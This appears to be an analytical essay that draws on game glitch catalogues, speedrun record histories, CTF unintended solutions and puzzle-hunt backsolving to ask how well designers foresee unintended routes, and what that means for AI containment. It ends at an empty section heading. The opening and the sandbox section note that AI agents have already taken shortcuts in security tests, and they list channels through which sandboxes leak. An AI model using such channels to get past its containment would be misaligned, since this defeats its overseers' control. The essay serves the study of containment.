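# What speedrunning, hacking contests and puzzle hunts show about designers' foresight, and what follows for AI containment

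## Designers, obstacles and people who search for ways round them

In video games, hacking contests and puzzle hunts, a designer sets a goal and puts obstacles in front of it, with a particular way past them in mind, called the intended route. Searchers are the people who try to reach the goal, and they often do not much care how. Any other way to reach the goal is an unintended route, and searchers in all three pastimes keep finding them, sometimes years after the designer finished work.

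These players like to film and write down what they did, so they have left a good record of how far ahead designers see. That record is relevant to AI containment, because developers try to keep AI systems within limits and a capable system may look for a way past them, much as a player does. AI agents have already taken such shortcuts in security tests. How often did designers foresee the routes that players found, and which ones did they miss? Does the answer also apply to an AI system that may be better at searching than its designer?

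### Three pastimes and an engineering problem

Speedrunning means finishing a video game as fast as possible. The players of each game agree on the rules, often by poll, and submit videos of their runs to a public leaderboard (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, *Automating Speedrun Routing*, 2021). One game usually has several leaderboards for different categories. In "any%", a runner may get from start to end by almost any means. The "100%" category requires every objective, and "glitchless" forbids glitches, meaning behaviour that the game's makers did not plan, usually caused by a programming or level-design error. In a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS), the maker uses software to prepare the button presses frame by frame and then plays them back, so human reflexes set no limit.

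Runners also use sequence breaks, in which they get an item or reach a place before the designer's order allows, or skip a required step. In the Nintendo game Metroid Prime, for example, a player can collect the Space Jump Boots right after landing on the planet by dashing sideways through the air from the top of the parked spaceship to a high ledge. The instructions are in Metroid 2002's *An Introduction to Sequence Breaking*, a guide by and for players.

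Capture the flag (CTF) is a computer security contest in which organisers deliberately put weaknesses into programs and teams try to exploit them. Each program is a challenge, and a team that cracks it obtains a flag, which *Beyond the Flag* (2026) defines as "a specific string of text", and submits it for points. *Poster* (Schneider, Neef and Koch, 2026), a retrospective on twenty years of a Berlin university team, describes two formats. In the Jeopardy format, all teams work on the same set of challenges, commonly for 24 to 48 hours. In attack-defence, each team runs its own copy of about eight vulnerable services and has to repair them while attacking the other teams' copies.

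An unintended solution is a way to reach the flag without solving the problem the author meant to set. *FlagGuessr*, by the contestant uncavohdmi, describes a challenge whose flag was in a file on the server. The planned solution used cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code in a web page so that it runs in another visitor's browser. The contestant found two other ways to the file, and the simplest way of all needed no cross-site scripting.

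A puzzle hunt is a competition in which teams solve a large set of linked puzzles. The best known, the MIT Mystery Hunt, starts at noon on a Friday and goes on until a team wins. *Post to be Named Later* (2024), an essay by one of the hunt's writers, compares it to an escape room that lasts more than sixty hours. The answer to a puzzle is almost always a word or phrase. The hunt has several rounds, and in each round teams use the answers to the ordinary puzzles, called feeders, to solve a further puzzle, called the metapuzzle.

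That structure lets a team that understands the metapuzzle work out what a missing feeder answer has to be and submit it without solving the feeder, which puzzlers call backsolving. *Solving Strategies* on puzzles.wiki gives the example of a missing answer that must start with a colour, have R as its second letter and have some connection with the number 21. GREEN DAY fits, because the band had a hit called "21 Guns". In one round of the 2026 Mystery Hunt, Alex Irpan's team lacked one answer out of 26, so Irpan wrote a script that tested dictionary words against the metapuzzle's constraints until it found the answer (Irpan 2026). A teammate had just backsolved another feeder in the same round using a theory about the metapuzzle that turned out to be wrong.

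AI containment means setting limits on what an AI system can reach or affect that are intended to hold whatever the system tries. The usual method is a sandbox, which *AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines as a controlled environment with explicit mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and the capture of evidence. Isolating an AI agent, a program in which an AI model carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, means restricting the files it can access, the network addresses it can contact and the passwords it holds. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists ways a sandbox can stop giving complete protection. A component may reach an unrestricted command line, call a helper tool that runs outside the sandbox, or communicate over an unfiltered channel. Each is an unintended route, like the dash from the spaceship.

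### The asymmetry

The designer has to close every route, while the searcher needs only one. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters when there are many searchers. Suppose each attempt has a small chance *p* of hitting on a route that works, and suppose *N* attempts are independent of each other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

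1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 in 10,000. A single attempt is hardly worth making. But if people make 10,000 attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.9999 to the power 10,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. With 50,000 attempts it is above 99%.

Popular games attract that kind of persistence. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) mentions the "Barrier Skip" in the Legend of Zelda game The Wind Waker. Players suspected that the skip was possible, but it took years before someone performed it, by accident, and more years before anyone could do it again.

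Real attempts are not independent, because searchers learn. Irpan (2020) describes the answer checker of a puzzle hunt as a "binary signal". A rejected guess gives the solver only a little information, that at least one assumption was false, but Irpan recommends guessing freely wherever the rules permit it. Searchers also share what they learn, so a runner's video or a CTF player's published solution lets the next person start where the last one stopped. Learning and sharing both raise *p* as the search goes on. Duplication works the other way, since ten thousand people who all try the same obvious thing have together made little more than one attempt. If no unintended route exists, *p* is zero and more attempts won't help. The formula therefore explains how a small chance of success on each attempt can become a large chance over many attempts, but it shouldn't be used to forecast a particular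 break.

The designer can defend a system by lowering *p* or by limiting *N*. If people make 10,000 attempts, cutting *p* from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 lowers the chance of a break from 63% to about 9.5%. Leaving *p* at 1 in 10,000 and allowing only 1,000 attempts has the same effect. But lowering *p* requires removing weaknesses, including ones nobody has thought of yet, while limiting *N* only requires counting attempts and stopping them at the limit.

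Puzzle hunts do limit *N*. After a string of wrong guesses on one puzzle, Irpan's team faced a lockout of more than ten minutes if the next guess failed, so they asked the organisers to confirm the last letter instead of risking it. A game publisher cannot impose such a limit, because buyers can go on trying for decades. Hacking contests limit *N* only partly. They end after a day or two, but organisers of online contests cannot effectively limit team size, and Schneider and colleagues expect the contests to become a race to spend the most on AI agents.

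A designer who searches for flaws harder and earlier than attackers do can still miss the ones they find. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* illustrates this with a large product that has a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of testing. Testers then find about one bug per thousand hours. An attacker who tests for a thousand hours a year finds one. Anderson says that a defender who tests for ten million hours a year finds 100,000 bugs, yet has only a 10% chance of having found the attacker's. (The stated assumptions in fact give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which is worse for the defender.) Doing ten thousand times as much testing helps the defender little, because different testers find different bugs.

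The trap depends on the system having very many separate flaws, and Anderson sees ways out. One fix may remove a whole family of bugs, or the designer may make the critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its flaws.

In *The worst truism in information security*, Alex Gaynor rejects the slogan that attackers need one flaw while defenders need perfection. Gaynor argues that defenders win when breaking in takes more effort than it is worth. Layers of protection force an attacker to chain several flaws together, and monitoring shifts the need for perfection to the attacker, who must avoid every mistake that could raise the alarm. The formula supports the point about layers when an attempt must beat them all at once. With two independent layers, each beaten 1 time in 10,000, an attempt has a 1 in 100 million chance of success, and 10,000 attempts will almost certainly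 fail. If the searcher can beat the first layer, keep that gain and then start on the second, the expected effort only doubles. Monitoring also helps here because it can take the gain away. Nothing happens to a speedrunner who fails ten thousand times, so the slogan fits games much better than it fits a well-monitored computer network.

### Route blocks and goal checks

Designers can use two kinds of obstacle, and a left-luggage office at a railway station has both. The locked gate across the yard behind the office is a route block, which closes one path to the suitcases but leaves others, such as the cellar stairs, open. The clerk who hands over a suitcase only in exchange for its ticket is a goal check, which tests a condition at the point where people get what they came for, whichever way they came in.

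With a goal check, the designer doesn't have to list every path. The check can still fail, because a thief may reach the shelves without passing the clerk. It can also check the wrong thing. The clerk checks tickets, not ownership, so a thief can use a ticket picked up from the floor.

The height of the ledge in Metroid Prime is a route block; once a player is up there, nothing else stops them from taking the boots. Hacking contests and puzzle hunts do have goal checks, in the scoreboard that accepts flags and the page that accepts answers, but these test only whether a team has the right string, and the organisers also care how the team got it. hxp's *Code Blue CTF Quals 2018* describes a challenge program that compared the user's input with the flag and did several suspicious things in the process. The solver ignored these and still got the flag, which looks the same on a scoreboard as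 one obtained the intended way. The challenge's author confirmed that this solution was unintended.

The same difference appears in speedrunning rules. The 100% category sets a condition on what a runner must have done by the end, and Groß and colleagues note that glitches are still common in it. A glitchless category restricts the route, so the community has to agree on what counts as a glitch and somebody has to check the video.

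### What counts as foresight

A designer foresaw an unintended route if they prevented it, allowed for it or at least tested for it before searchers used it. As an example of prevention, writers of metapuzzles sometimes build them to make backsolving harder, according to puzzles.wiki's *Glossary of Puzzle Hunt Terms*. Allowing for a route means leaving it open and making sure that taking it breaks nothing. In the game Super Metroid, players who enter an area without the supposedly required equipment almost never get stuck or crash the game, and Fandom's *Sequence Breaking* takes this as a sign that the designers knew players would do it. As an example of testing, experienced players at the Technical University of Berlin try out the students' challenges in a trial run for the yearly contest. A trial run counts as foresight about a route only if the testers were looking for routes of that kind.

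This standard is generous, but it does not count a general expectation that players will find *something*, or a repair made after players have published the trick.

Applying it requires knowing what the designer intended, which is often hard. Metroid 2002 rightly hedges when it defines sequence breaking as doing things "the developers probably didn't intend". Groß and colleagues quote the games scholar Newman, who says a designer's intent is "difficult to assert". Intent is easier to establish for a hacking challenge, because people can ask its designer.

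The evidence is uneven in other ways too. Catalogues of glitches show what kinds of mistake designers make, but Forward and colleagues warn that their lists hold only the bugs that players knew of and thought worth recording, and without the source code they could not be sure a behaviour was unintended. Histories of speedrun records show when a route came into use, but a late date can mean either that the route was well hidden or that few people were looking. Comparing a game with its revised version shows which routes the publisher closed and whether players found new ones, but not what the designers knew before the first release. Organisers of hacking contests and writers of puzzle hunts can say what they intended, but they choose which episodes to tell. Solvers' accounts could correct them, but these are getting rarer. For the Berlin team's yearly contest, the website CTFtime has eleven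 from 2019, four from 2020 to 2024 combined, and one from 2025. None of these sources counts the designs that nobody got round, so they can't give a failure rate. Controlled tests come closer, because an experimenter who plants the flaws knows how many there were to find, but the tasks are artificial and the searchers have little time. Observations of AI agents are the most relevant to containment, but they go out of date fastest.

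## Catalogues of game glitches

Players who find a glitch often describe it on a fan-run wiki and link to a video that proves it. Forward and colleagues took 237 of these glitches from the Super Mario Wiki and identified the programming weakness that made each one possible. The glitches come from four Nintendo games in which the player runs and jumps through obstacle courses as Mario: Super Mario Bros. (1985), Super Mario Bros. 3 (1988), Super Mario World (1990) and Super Mario 64 (1996). The three older games show a flat world from the side, and Toshihiko Nakago was a programmer on all of them. A larger team made Super Mario 64, which takes place in large three-dimensional spaces.

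The games span eleven years at one company, so the catalogue gives some idea of whether designers repeat the same kinds of mistakes.

### Sorting 237 glitches

The researchers started from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of programming mistakes that lead to bugs. One researcher sorted the glitches of the three 2D games, and another those of Super Mario 64. A third merged the two sets of labels, and the whole team discussed the result until they agreed.

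The researchers explain their reasoning with a glitch from Super Mario Bros. that lets Mario jump off a wall in mid-air. In every frame, the game moves Mario and then pushes him out of any wall he has entered. For an instant, his foot can rest on a brick inside the wall. If the player presses jump at that moment, the game detects a solid block under Mario and allows the jump. The researchers labelled this "incorrect behavior order" because the game processes the jump before it has finished processing the movement.

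They ended up with 32 labels, including seven they invented because the public list had nothing suitable. They grouped the labels under the headings of an older scheme called the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, which has eight headings despite its name. Six of the eight appeared in the games.

| Kind of weakness | Super Mario Bros. | Super Mario Bros. 3 | Super Mario World | Super Mario 64 | All four |
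|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and state | 9 (28%) | 22 (41%) | 14 (39%) | 62 (54%) | 107 (45%) |
| Errors | 4 (12%) | 11 (20%) | 6 (17%) | 25 (22%) | 46 (19%) |
| Input validation and representation | 16 (50%) | 15 (28%) | 5 (14%) | 6 (5%) | 42 (18%) |
| Code quality | 2 (6%) | 5 (9%) | 9 (25%) | 5 (4%) | 21 (9%) |
| Environment | 1 (3%) | 1 (2%) | 2 (6%) | 16 (14%) | 20 (8%) |
| Misuse of a programming interface | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (under 1%) |
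| Total | 32 | 54 | 36 | 115 | 237 |

"Time and state" covers mistakes involving the order of events or the information the program stores. The most common, with 32 glitches, is incomplete cleanup, in which the game fails to clear information it no longer needs. For example, if a hammer kills Mario while he is climbing a vine in one level of Super Mario Bros., he restarts the level still climbing, even though there is no vine there.

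"Input validation and representation" includes numbers that grow too large for the space reserved for them. For example, a player of Super Mario Bros. who has 128 lives and loses one gets a "game over". The paper's text gives this category's share as a third of all the glitches, but its table gives 42 out of 237, or 18%. "Errors" mostly covers situations that the programmers did not prepare for. "Environment" consists entirely of badly placed boundaries, such as a wall in Super Mario 64 from which Mario can jump onto a castle roof meant to be out of reach.

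The researchers inferred the cause of each glitch from what happens on the screen. They chose not to inspect the games' code, although reconstructed versions exist. They reproduced all but three of the glitches in the 2D games, but relied on other players' videos for Super Mario 64 because they lacked the skill to perform its glitches. They gave nearly every glitch a single label, even where two might have fitted.

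The paper describes its subject as the glitches that speedrunners exploit, but many entries on the list don't help a runner finish sooner, such as an enemy turning invisible or the player losing 128 lives at once. The 237 entries are therefore a count of mistakes, only some of which opened an unintended route.

### What changed in eleven years

Between Super Mario Bros. and Super Mario 64, input errors fell from 50% of the listed glitches to 5%, while errors of time and state rose from 28% to 54%. The program grew from about 8,000 lines of code to more than 600,000, and the list of glitches grew from 32 to 115. Forward and colleagues suggest that Nintendo's programmers made fewer simple errors because they had more experience and better tools, while the larger program had more state and more complex interactions that could go wrong. If this is right, designers learn to prevent the kinds of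 error they know, but new kinds arise from interactions between the parts of a larger system.

The raw counts fit the claim about simple errors. The four games have 16, 15, 5 and 6 input errors, in order of release, so these errors became rarer even though the last program was some 75 times as long as the first. (The line counts are only roughly comparable. Super Mario Bros. is in assembly language, where each line does very little, and its count leaves out data, comments and labels.)

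It is less clear that the programmers learned anything. Forward and colleagues also credit the move from assembly to the higher-level language C, though they infer, rather than document, which language each game used. The older consoles had so little memory that programmers needed tricks known to cause bugs. With more memory and a better language, programmers can make fewer of these errors without foreseeing any of them. This still helps designers, because a single change that removes a whole class of bugs is one of Anderson's ways out.

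The claim about new kinds of error has less support. Errors of time and state take up a larger share of the later lists mainly because input errors dropped out. Excluding input errors, time and state accounts for 56% of glitches in Super Mario Bros., 56% in Super Mario Bros. 3, 45% in Super Mario World and 57% in Super Mario 64, which shows no trend. Almost every category except input errors grew together between the first game and the last, with time-and-state glitches rising from 9 to 62, "errors" from 4 to 25 and bad boundaries from 1 to 16.

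Many of the later mistakes also repeated old ones. Incomplete cleanup accounts for 2, 7, 8 and 15 glitches in the four games, so Nintendo had made this mistake by 1985 and kept making it. It is probably harder to prevent than a failure to check input. A programmer can check an input where it enters the program, but cleanup has to undo every effect of a situation however the situation ends, even if the player dies halfway up a vine.

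Some kinds of glitch seem new in Super Mario 64, but the difference may come from how the glitches were labelled. Super Mario 64 has 17 glitches in which the game checks a condition and then acts on the result too late, and the 2D games have none. The 2D games have 14 glitches labelled as synchronisation faults, a label never used for Super Mario 64. Different people sorted the two sets, so they may have given different names to similar faults. The broad headings are less affected, because all of these labels fall under "time and state".

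Interactions between a game's features are likely to cause trouble because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features. If 10 features can all affect each other, there are 45 pairs to test. With 40 features there are 780, without counting the order and timing of the player's actions. Truelove, Santana de Almeida and Ahmed (2021) surveyed 47 game developers for *We'll Fix It in Post*, and one developer said that testing every action might be feasible, but testing every sequence of actions in every context usually is not.

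The Mario glitch list, though, grew less than fourfold while the program grew about 75-fold. Either the programmers prevented many glitches, or players have found and recorded only a small part of those that exist. We can't tell which from a catalogue of known glitches.

Forward and colleagues also looked briefly at the wiki's list for Super Mario Maker 2, a 2019 game that imitates the 2D games without sharing their code. Players can still pass through surfaces, and enemies and slopes still interact strangely. So Nintendo was still releasing games with such glitches 34 years after Super Mario Bros.

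### Four false assumptions

Forward and colleagues explain several glitches closely enough to show what the programmers must have taken for granted.

In Super Mario 64, Koopa the Quick races Mario to a flagpole. Mario triggers the race by coming near Koopa, but if he is in the air at that moment, the clock doesn't start until he lands. Dropping into a cannon doesn't count as landing, so a player can shoot Mario past Koopa from one cannon and then go on from cannon to cannon until he lands at the flagpole. The clock then starts with Mario already at the finish, and he wins in zero seconds. The programmers assumed that Mario would land close to where he triggered the race, as he does after an ordinary jump.

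The same game has a yellow rabbit called MIPS that Mario can catch and carry. The player has Mario pick up the rabbit and stand with his back against a locked door. The game checks Mario's position and finds it within the permitted area. Then the player puts the rabbit down. The figure of Mario holding the rabbit is larger than the ordinary figure, so the game shifts him a few pixels backwards, and it does not check his position again. The shift takes him through the locked door, a route block meant to keep part of the castle closed until he has made more progress. The false assumption was that such a small adjustment to a legal position must give another legal position.

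Super Mario Bros. has code to free Mario if he ends up inside a wall, which should never happen. The code moves him backwards until he is out. The programmers assumed that he would still be facing the way he was going when he entered. But a player can turn Mario round just before he is pushed into the wall, so that moving backwards takes him through it and out the far side. Speedrunners use this to skip whole sections.

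The strangest of the four is a run of Super Mario World in which the player SethBling reaches the end of the game in 45 seconds without completing a level. On the first level, SethBling jumps and throws shells until various objects sit at exact pixel positions. The game stores these positions as numbers, which together form the address of a place in the console's memory. SethBling then uses a flaw in how the game loads objects to make the console jump to that address and run the instructions there, which play the closing credits. The programmers assumed that a shell's position would only record where the shell was, and that a player could not use it to choose which part of the program ran next.

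The assumptions about landing, small adjustments and facing hold in nearly all ordinary play, so a tester playing normally would have had little reason to doubt them. The game could have caught two of the glitches with later checks, by rejecting a race time of zero and by checking Mario's position again after he put the rabbit down.

A goal check would have done much less against SethBling. Even if the credits code first tested whether Mario had beaten the final enemy, a player who can choose where the console jumps could jump to the instruction just after the test. A goal check is only reliable if the searcher can't tamper with the program that runs it.

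### Carrying on in an impossible state

Most software refuses an action or stops when it encounters a situation that should be impossible. Games tend to keep running and try to correct the problem. Forward and colleagues think this makes sense for players, who would rather see something odd than lose their progress in a crash. One of the six players interviewed for *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (Backus, 2025) had nearly finished Dark Souls 3 when a corrupted file wiped out everything.

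Developers seem to share these priorities. Truelove and colleagues sorted 12,122 bug fixes from the update notes of 30 popular games and checked which ones the publishers had released urgently. Of 580 fixes for crashes, 38% came in urgent updates, the highest share for any kind of bug. Exploits, meaning bugs that let players gain an unfair benefit, had the lowest share. Yet when the researchers asked developers which bugs were likely to do severe harm, exploits drew the most "strongly agree" answers behind only crashes and faults in the player's actions. The researchers could not explain the mismatch.

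Keeping the game running has a drawback for the designer, because the searcher can go on acting in a situation for which nobody designed obstacles. A crash ends the attempt. In Super Mario 64, a mole pops up from one hole after another, and the game chooses the next hole each time Mario kills it. If Mario kills it from very far away, no hole is suitable and the game crashes, so the runner gains nothing.

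The same game also keeps running after a much stranger error, and players do gain from this one. The game stores Mario's position as a number with a very wide range, but checks whether he has hit something using a number that only runs from −32,768 to 32,767 and then starts again. The check therefore treats positions 65,536 units apart as the same. If Mario moves fast enough, he can land far outside the level in a place where the game still detects solid ground. Players call these places parallel universes and use them to get through levels with as few button presses as possible, although building up enough speed takes 12 hours.

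Cosmodoc's *Bugs and Oversights*, a list of errors in the game Cosmo's Cosmic Adventure, has a smaller example of the same thing. In one unusually built map, a player who falls into a bottomless pit goes past the end of the map data and the player's position wraps round to the start, so the player can stand on solid tiles near the top of the map while falling out of the bottom.

Super Mario Bros. has the Minus World, an endless underwater level that nobody designed, which players reach by getting Mario through a wall. Shigeru Miyamoto, the game's creator, said it was unintended, but later said it is also a feature because it does not crash the game.

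If games stopped whenever something impossible happened, some of these routes would close, but only where the program could detect the problem. Of the four glitches above, only the push through the wall begins with the game detecting an illegal state. In the whole catalogue, 32 of the 237 glitches (about one in seven) are labelled as mishandling an exceptional or illegal state. Designers would have to add many checks before stopping did much good.

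Returning Mario to his last known legal position would also prevent the push through the wall, and would be less disruptive than a crash. The game would then not have to infer which way to push him.

### Other ways of sorting glitches

A catalogue of four games by one company may reflect Nintendo's practices more than those of designers in general. Wilma Alice Bainbridge and William Sims Bainbridge covered more games in *Creative uses of software errors* (2007), which Forward and colleagues describe. They collected 751 glitches from 155 games, about five per game compared with 59 per game in the Mario study, and assigned a cause to 580. Their ten labels are broad. For example, "bad code" covers programming errors in general, so it doesn't specify what mistake the programmer made.

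In *What went wrong* (2010), Chris Lewis, Jim Whitehead and Noah Wardrip-Fruin sorted bugs by how they appear to the player. According to *Investigating the Prominence and Severity of Bugs and Glitches Within Games* (Backus, 2025), they worked from videos players uploaded to YouTube. They identified 11 types, some of which concern events over time, such as an object staying in an impossible position for a while.

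Forward and colleagues find two kinds of glitch in all three schemes. One is the badly drawn boundary, which matches the Bainbridges' "model discrepancy" and Lewis and colleagues' "invalid position". The match is convincing and suggests that designers of very different games misjudge where a player can go.

The other kind is a bad response to a strange situation, and here the labels seem to match less closely. The Bainbridges' label, "bizarre maneuver", refers to players doing something odd. Lewis and colleagues' label, "artificial stupidity", can cover failures that happen without players doing anything odd. Backus, for example, applies it to a computer-controlled ghost that got stuck on a piece of furniture while the players stood around laughing at it.

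Later researchers found bugs that the 11 types did not cover. Truelove and colleagues added nine types, including crashes and exploits, to classify the bugs in the update notes they studied. They point out that gameplay videos miss bugs in values hidden from players. In *Deriving and Evaluating a Detailed Taxonomy of Game Bugs*, Butt, Sherin and colleagues (2023) derived 63 categories from 189 sources, including research papers, videos and developers' accounts of their own projects. They found that the 2010 scheme left out crashes and bugs in navigation, sound, network connection and game balance.

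Some of this growth comes from dividing the same glitches into narrower categories. But a designer using the 2010 list as a checklist would have found no category for exploits, the only one defined by players getting something they shouldn't.

All of these schemes classify faults, so they leave out routes that designers failed to foresee but that involve no fault. Groß and colleagues describe a scheme of Newman's that instead classifies what speedrunners do. Runners may exploit inconsistencies, for example by passing through walls, or manipulate the game's inner workings, as SethBling did. Newman also includes "hidden affordances", which means making the best possible use of features the designers included on purpose. In The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time, the hero moves faster backwards than forwards, so runners cross much of the game's world in reverse. The movement code may be working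 exactly as written, so a search for programming errors could easily miss this.

### Why players go looking

People attempt glitches for reasons that have little to do with winning. Drawing on earlier research into players' motives, Backus suggests that some want to master a game completely, some want to uncover everything in it, and some enjoy the company of others doing the same. Backus's six interviewees were all graduate students in one university department, so they can't represent players in general. They were familiar with speedrunning, and those Backus quotes saw nothing wrong with using glitches in it, but they objected when somebody used a glitch to beat another person.

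Backus also watched a recording of a group playing Call of Duty: Warzone. One player had heard about a glitch that puts a gun turret on top of a truck. The group tried it and it worked, but the truck sank into the ground, became almost impossible to drive and got a teammate killed. The group thought it was hilarious, and one of them said, "We gotta do that again." If people enjoy even failed attempts, a designer can't count on failure to discourage them.

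Several interviewees said that a bug is funny at first and then becomes frustrating, and one put the limit at about 15 times. A popular game may have millions of players, but most of them probably contribute very little to the search for unintended routes. A few people who are still interested after the thousandth try are more likely to do the long searches.

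## Speedrun records over time

Speedrun record histories can show whether players eventually run out of faster routes, which glitch catalogues can't because they rarely give dates. Nintendo could not alter a cartridge it had already sold, so the record history of an old game shows how long players keep improving their times when the design stays fixed.

### A power law in 1,731 records

In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) measured how much each world record improved on the one before. They took the 100 most popular games on the leaderboard site speedrun.com in October 2022 and kept every category with at least 50 world records. That left 25 categories and 1,731 records.

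The improvements shrank roughly as a power law, meaning in proportion to a fixed power of the number of records so far. The model is

log log(*R*ₜ / *R*ₜ₊₁) = *a* + *b* log *t*

Here *R*ₜ is the time of the *t*-th record in a category and *R*ₜ₊₁ is the time of the record that replaced it. The inner logarithm, log(*R*ₜ / *R*ₜ₊₁), is close to the fraction of time saved when the saving is small. The outer logarithm turns a power law into a straight line, where *a* sets the size of the first improvement and *b* sets how fast later improvements shrink. Each category has its own *a* and *b*. When Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records of every category, the averages were *a* = −2.03 and *b* = −1.30.

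For a hypothetical category with exactly these averages and none of the full model's random noise, undoing the outer logarithm gives log(*R*ₜ / *R*ₜ₊₁) = *e*^*a* × *t*^*b*, or 0.131 × *t*^−1.30. The next record cuts the first time by about 12%, the tenth by 0.7% and the fiftieth by 0.08%, which is a quarter of a second in a five-minute game. If the curve continued forever, all the gains after the fiftieth record would together cut the time by roughly another 13%, with about half of that saving still to come at the 500th record.

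This forecast depends heavily on *b*. Fitting the first 50 records of each category instead of the first ten gave *a* = −2.48 and *b* = −0.93, which makes the later gains much larger.

| Typical reduction in the record, ignoring noise | Fit to first 10 records | Fit to first 50 records |
|---|---|---|
| When the 1st record falls | 12% | 8% |
| When the 10th record falls | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| When the 50th record falls | 0.08% | 0.2% |
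| Over the 50 improvements after the 50th record | 2.5% | 7% |
| Over all improvements after the 50th record | 13% | no limit short of 100% |

If *b* is below −1, the record approaches a floor above zero. Otherwise the formula has it falling towards zero, which no real game allows. The estimates of *b* lie on both sides of −1, so Erdil and Sevilla could not say whether the typical category was approaching a floor. Every game must have a fastest possible time, but past records don't show what it is.

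Individual improvements also vary widely around the curve. At any point, the top of the model's 95% range for the size of a gain is about 54 times the bottom. A few categories contain what the paper calls a trend break, where slow progress suddenly becomes fast. The model does not predict these breaks, and because no category has more than one, Erdil and Sevilla had too few to test an explanation.

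Large jumps also made the records harder to forecast. After seeing ten records per category, the model's forecasts of later improvements were off by 0.59% on average, compared with 0.77% for a forecast of no further improvement. On a measure that gives large misses more weight, the errors were 3.20% and 3.33%, because both forecasts missed the same few jumps. A designer could use the curve to predict ordinary improvements, but not when someone will find a way to skip half the game.

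### More than repeated attempts

Repetition alone cannot explain so many records. Suppose runners kept making independent attempts of the same quality, and each attempt had a 10% chance of beating the current record. Somebody would beat it after about ten tries. On average, each attempt would then have about a 5% chance of beating the new record, so the next would take about 20 tries. Erdil and Sevilla prove that under these conditions the wait grows by a factor of about 2.7 with each record. A category would then need about 10^21 attempts to reach its fiftieth record.

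All 25 categories reached that point, and the time between records stayed constant or grew slowly. Runners must therefore have made far more attempts over time, or better ones. Better attempts seem much more likely, since runners practise and copy each other's tricks.

The economist Charles Jones offers another explanation for steady progress. If any set of ideas can be combined, 10 ideas give about 1,000 combinations to try and 20 give about a million, so the number of possible attempts grows exponentially as people learn. Glitches combine in this way. Erdil and Sevilla are unconvinced, because a model that lets the number of attempts grow at whatever rate is needed could fit any history.

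The sample overrepresents games in which runners keep finding improvements, because it includes only categories with at least 50 records. A game whose runners ran out of improvements after ten records is missing. A larger sample of 53 categories gave similar results, but it had the same 50-record minimum.

### Super Mario Bros.

The earliest recorded speedrun of Super Mario Bros., from April 1999, took 9 minutes 51 seconds. The record was down to 5:14 by January 2004, and Andrew Gardikis reached 5:00.355 in April 2007. Runners have since taken only six more seconds off that time in nearly 20 years. On 31 October 2026, a runner called Niftski finished in 4:54.299. Velasco reported in *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy* (2026) that this was 0.034 seconds (two frames) slower than the best tool-assisted run under comparable rules.

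Some of the early drop came from a change of rules. The organisation that kept the first records banned glitches, and Gardikis sent the 2007 run to a site that allowed them. Among other tricks, the run used a "wrong warp", in which the player takes a pipe before the game has updated the pipe's destination and comes out somewhere else.

In most levels, the game moves on to the next level only at fixed moments 21 frames (about 0.35 seconds) apart. A player who finishes slightly early has to wait for the next moment, so a small improvement in play often saves nothing. The last level has no such wait. In September 2023, Niftski became the first person to match the tool-assisted run in every level before it. The eight records since then have all come from faster play in the last level and have saved a third of a second in total.

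The unintended routes in this game save little time. The record without glitches is 5:02.685, so all the glitches that players have found and can use save 8.4 seconds, or less than 3%. Tool-assisted runs with and without glitches differ by almost the same amount, so human clumsiness doesn't explain the small saving. The developers' own hidden warp zones save far more, because they let a runner skip 24 of the 32 levels. The record for playing all 32 is 18:49.972.

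### Years between suspicion and success

Unintended routes let speedrunners skip most of The Wind Waker. Its designers put a magical barrier in front of the final part. According to Kotaku's *Wind Waker Speedrunner Finds Glitch People Thought Was Impossible*, the barrier is absurdly high, and the game throws the hero, Link, back out if he gets behind it. The designers had evidently considered that players might climb over it or slip through.

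Players worked on the barrier for years. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *History*, a dated list kept by the game's runners, has a player getting behind its first invisible wall in June 2010 and another testing a theory for a complete skip in October 2012. By 2016 there was a bounty of at least $800 for the Barrier Skip. That August, a player got through in the high-definition remake with a glitch that let Link build up extreme speed. Nobody understood how to repeat it until a player recorded the exact controller inputs the following year, Kotaku reported. (Forward and colleagues describe the wait as "years", but Kotaku puts it at about one.)

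In the original GameCube version, which didn't have the speed glitch, no one got past the barrier until 5 July 2019. Shortly before, players had learned to make Link fire unlimited arrows. If he fires enough inside the castle, the game removes other objects to free memory. The arrows stay in memory when he walks outside, so the game doesn't load the barrier and he can cross the bridge, as Kotaku explains. The designers had made the barrier hard to climb or pass through, but neither protection worked unless the game had enough memory to load the barrier.

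Between the end of 2014 and July 2018, 22 records cut the record time by 21 minutes, to 3:48:17. Seven records between 12 and 28 July 2019 then brought it down to 1:15:20. One of the seven cut the time by 30% in a single day, at a point where both versions of Erdil and Sevilla's formula give a typical gain of less than 0.2%. The record fell so sharply because, according to ZeldaSpeedRuns, once runners knew that filling the memory made obstacles disappear, they found easier ways to fill it and planned new routes that used them.

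Metroid Prime had a similar delay for a different reason. In 2009 runners found a glitch that let them leave the normal playing area and, in theory, bypass the first form of the final boss. Getting there required a second glitch that gave them unlimited speed but scrambled the picture, so they had to steer almost blind. Kotaku reports that it took nine years to find a usable method. The runner Vertigo lured an enemy to the top of a tunnel and let it knock the player's character out of bounds, which left the picture intact. This saved nearly a minute in the any% category and almost ten minutes in a category where runners collect as few upgrades as possible.

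The question of when players found a route can therefore have several answers. Metroid Prime runners knew the way round the boss in 2009, but a designer watching only the records would have seen no sign of it for nine years.

### Effort and execution

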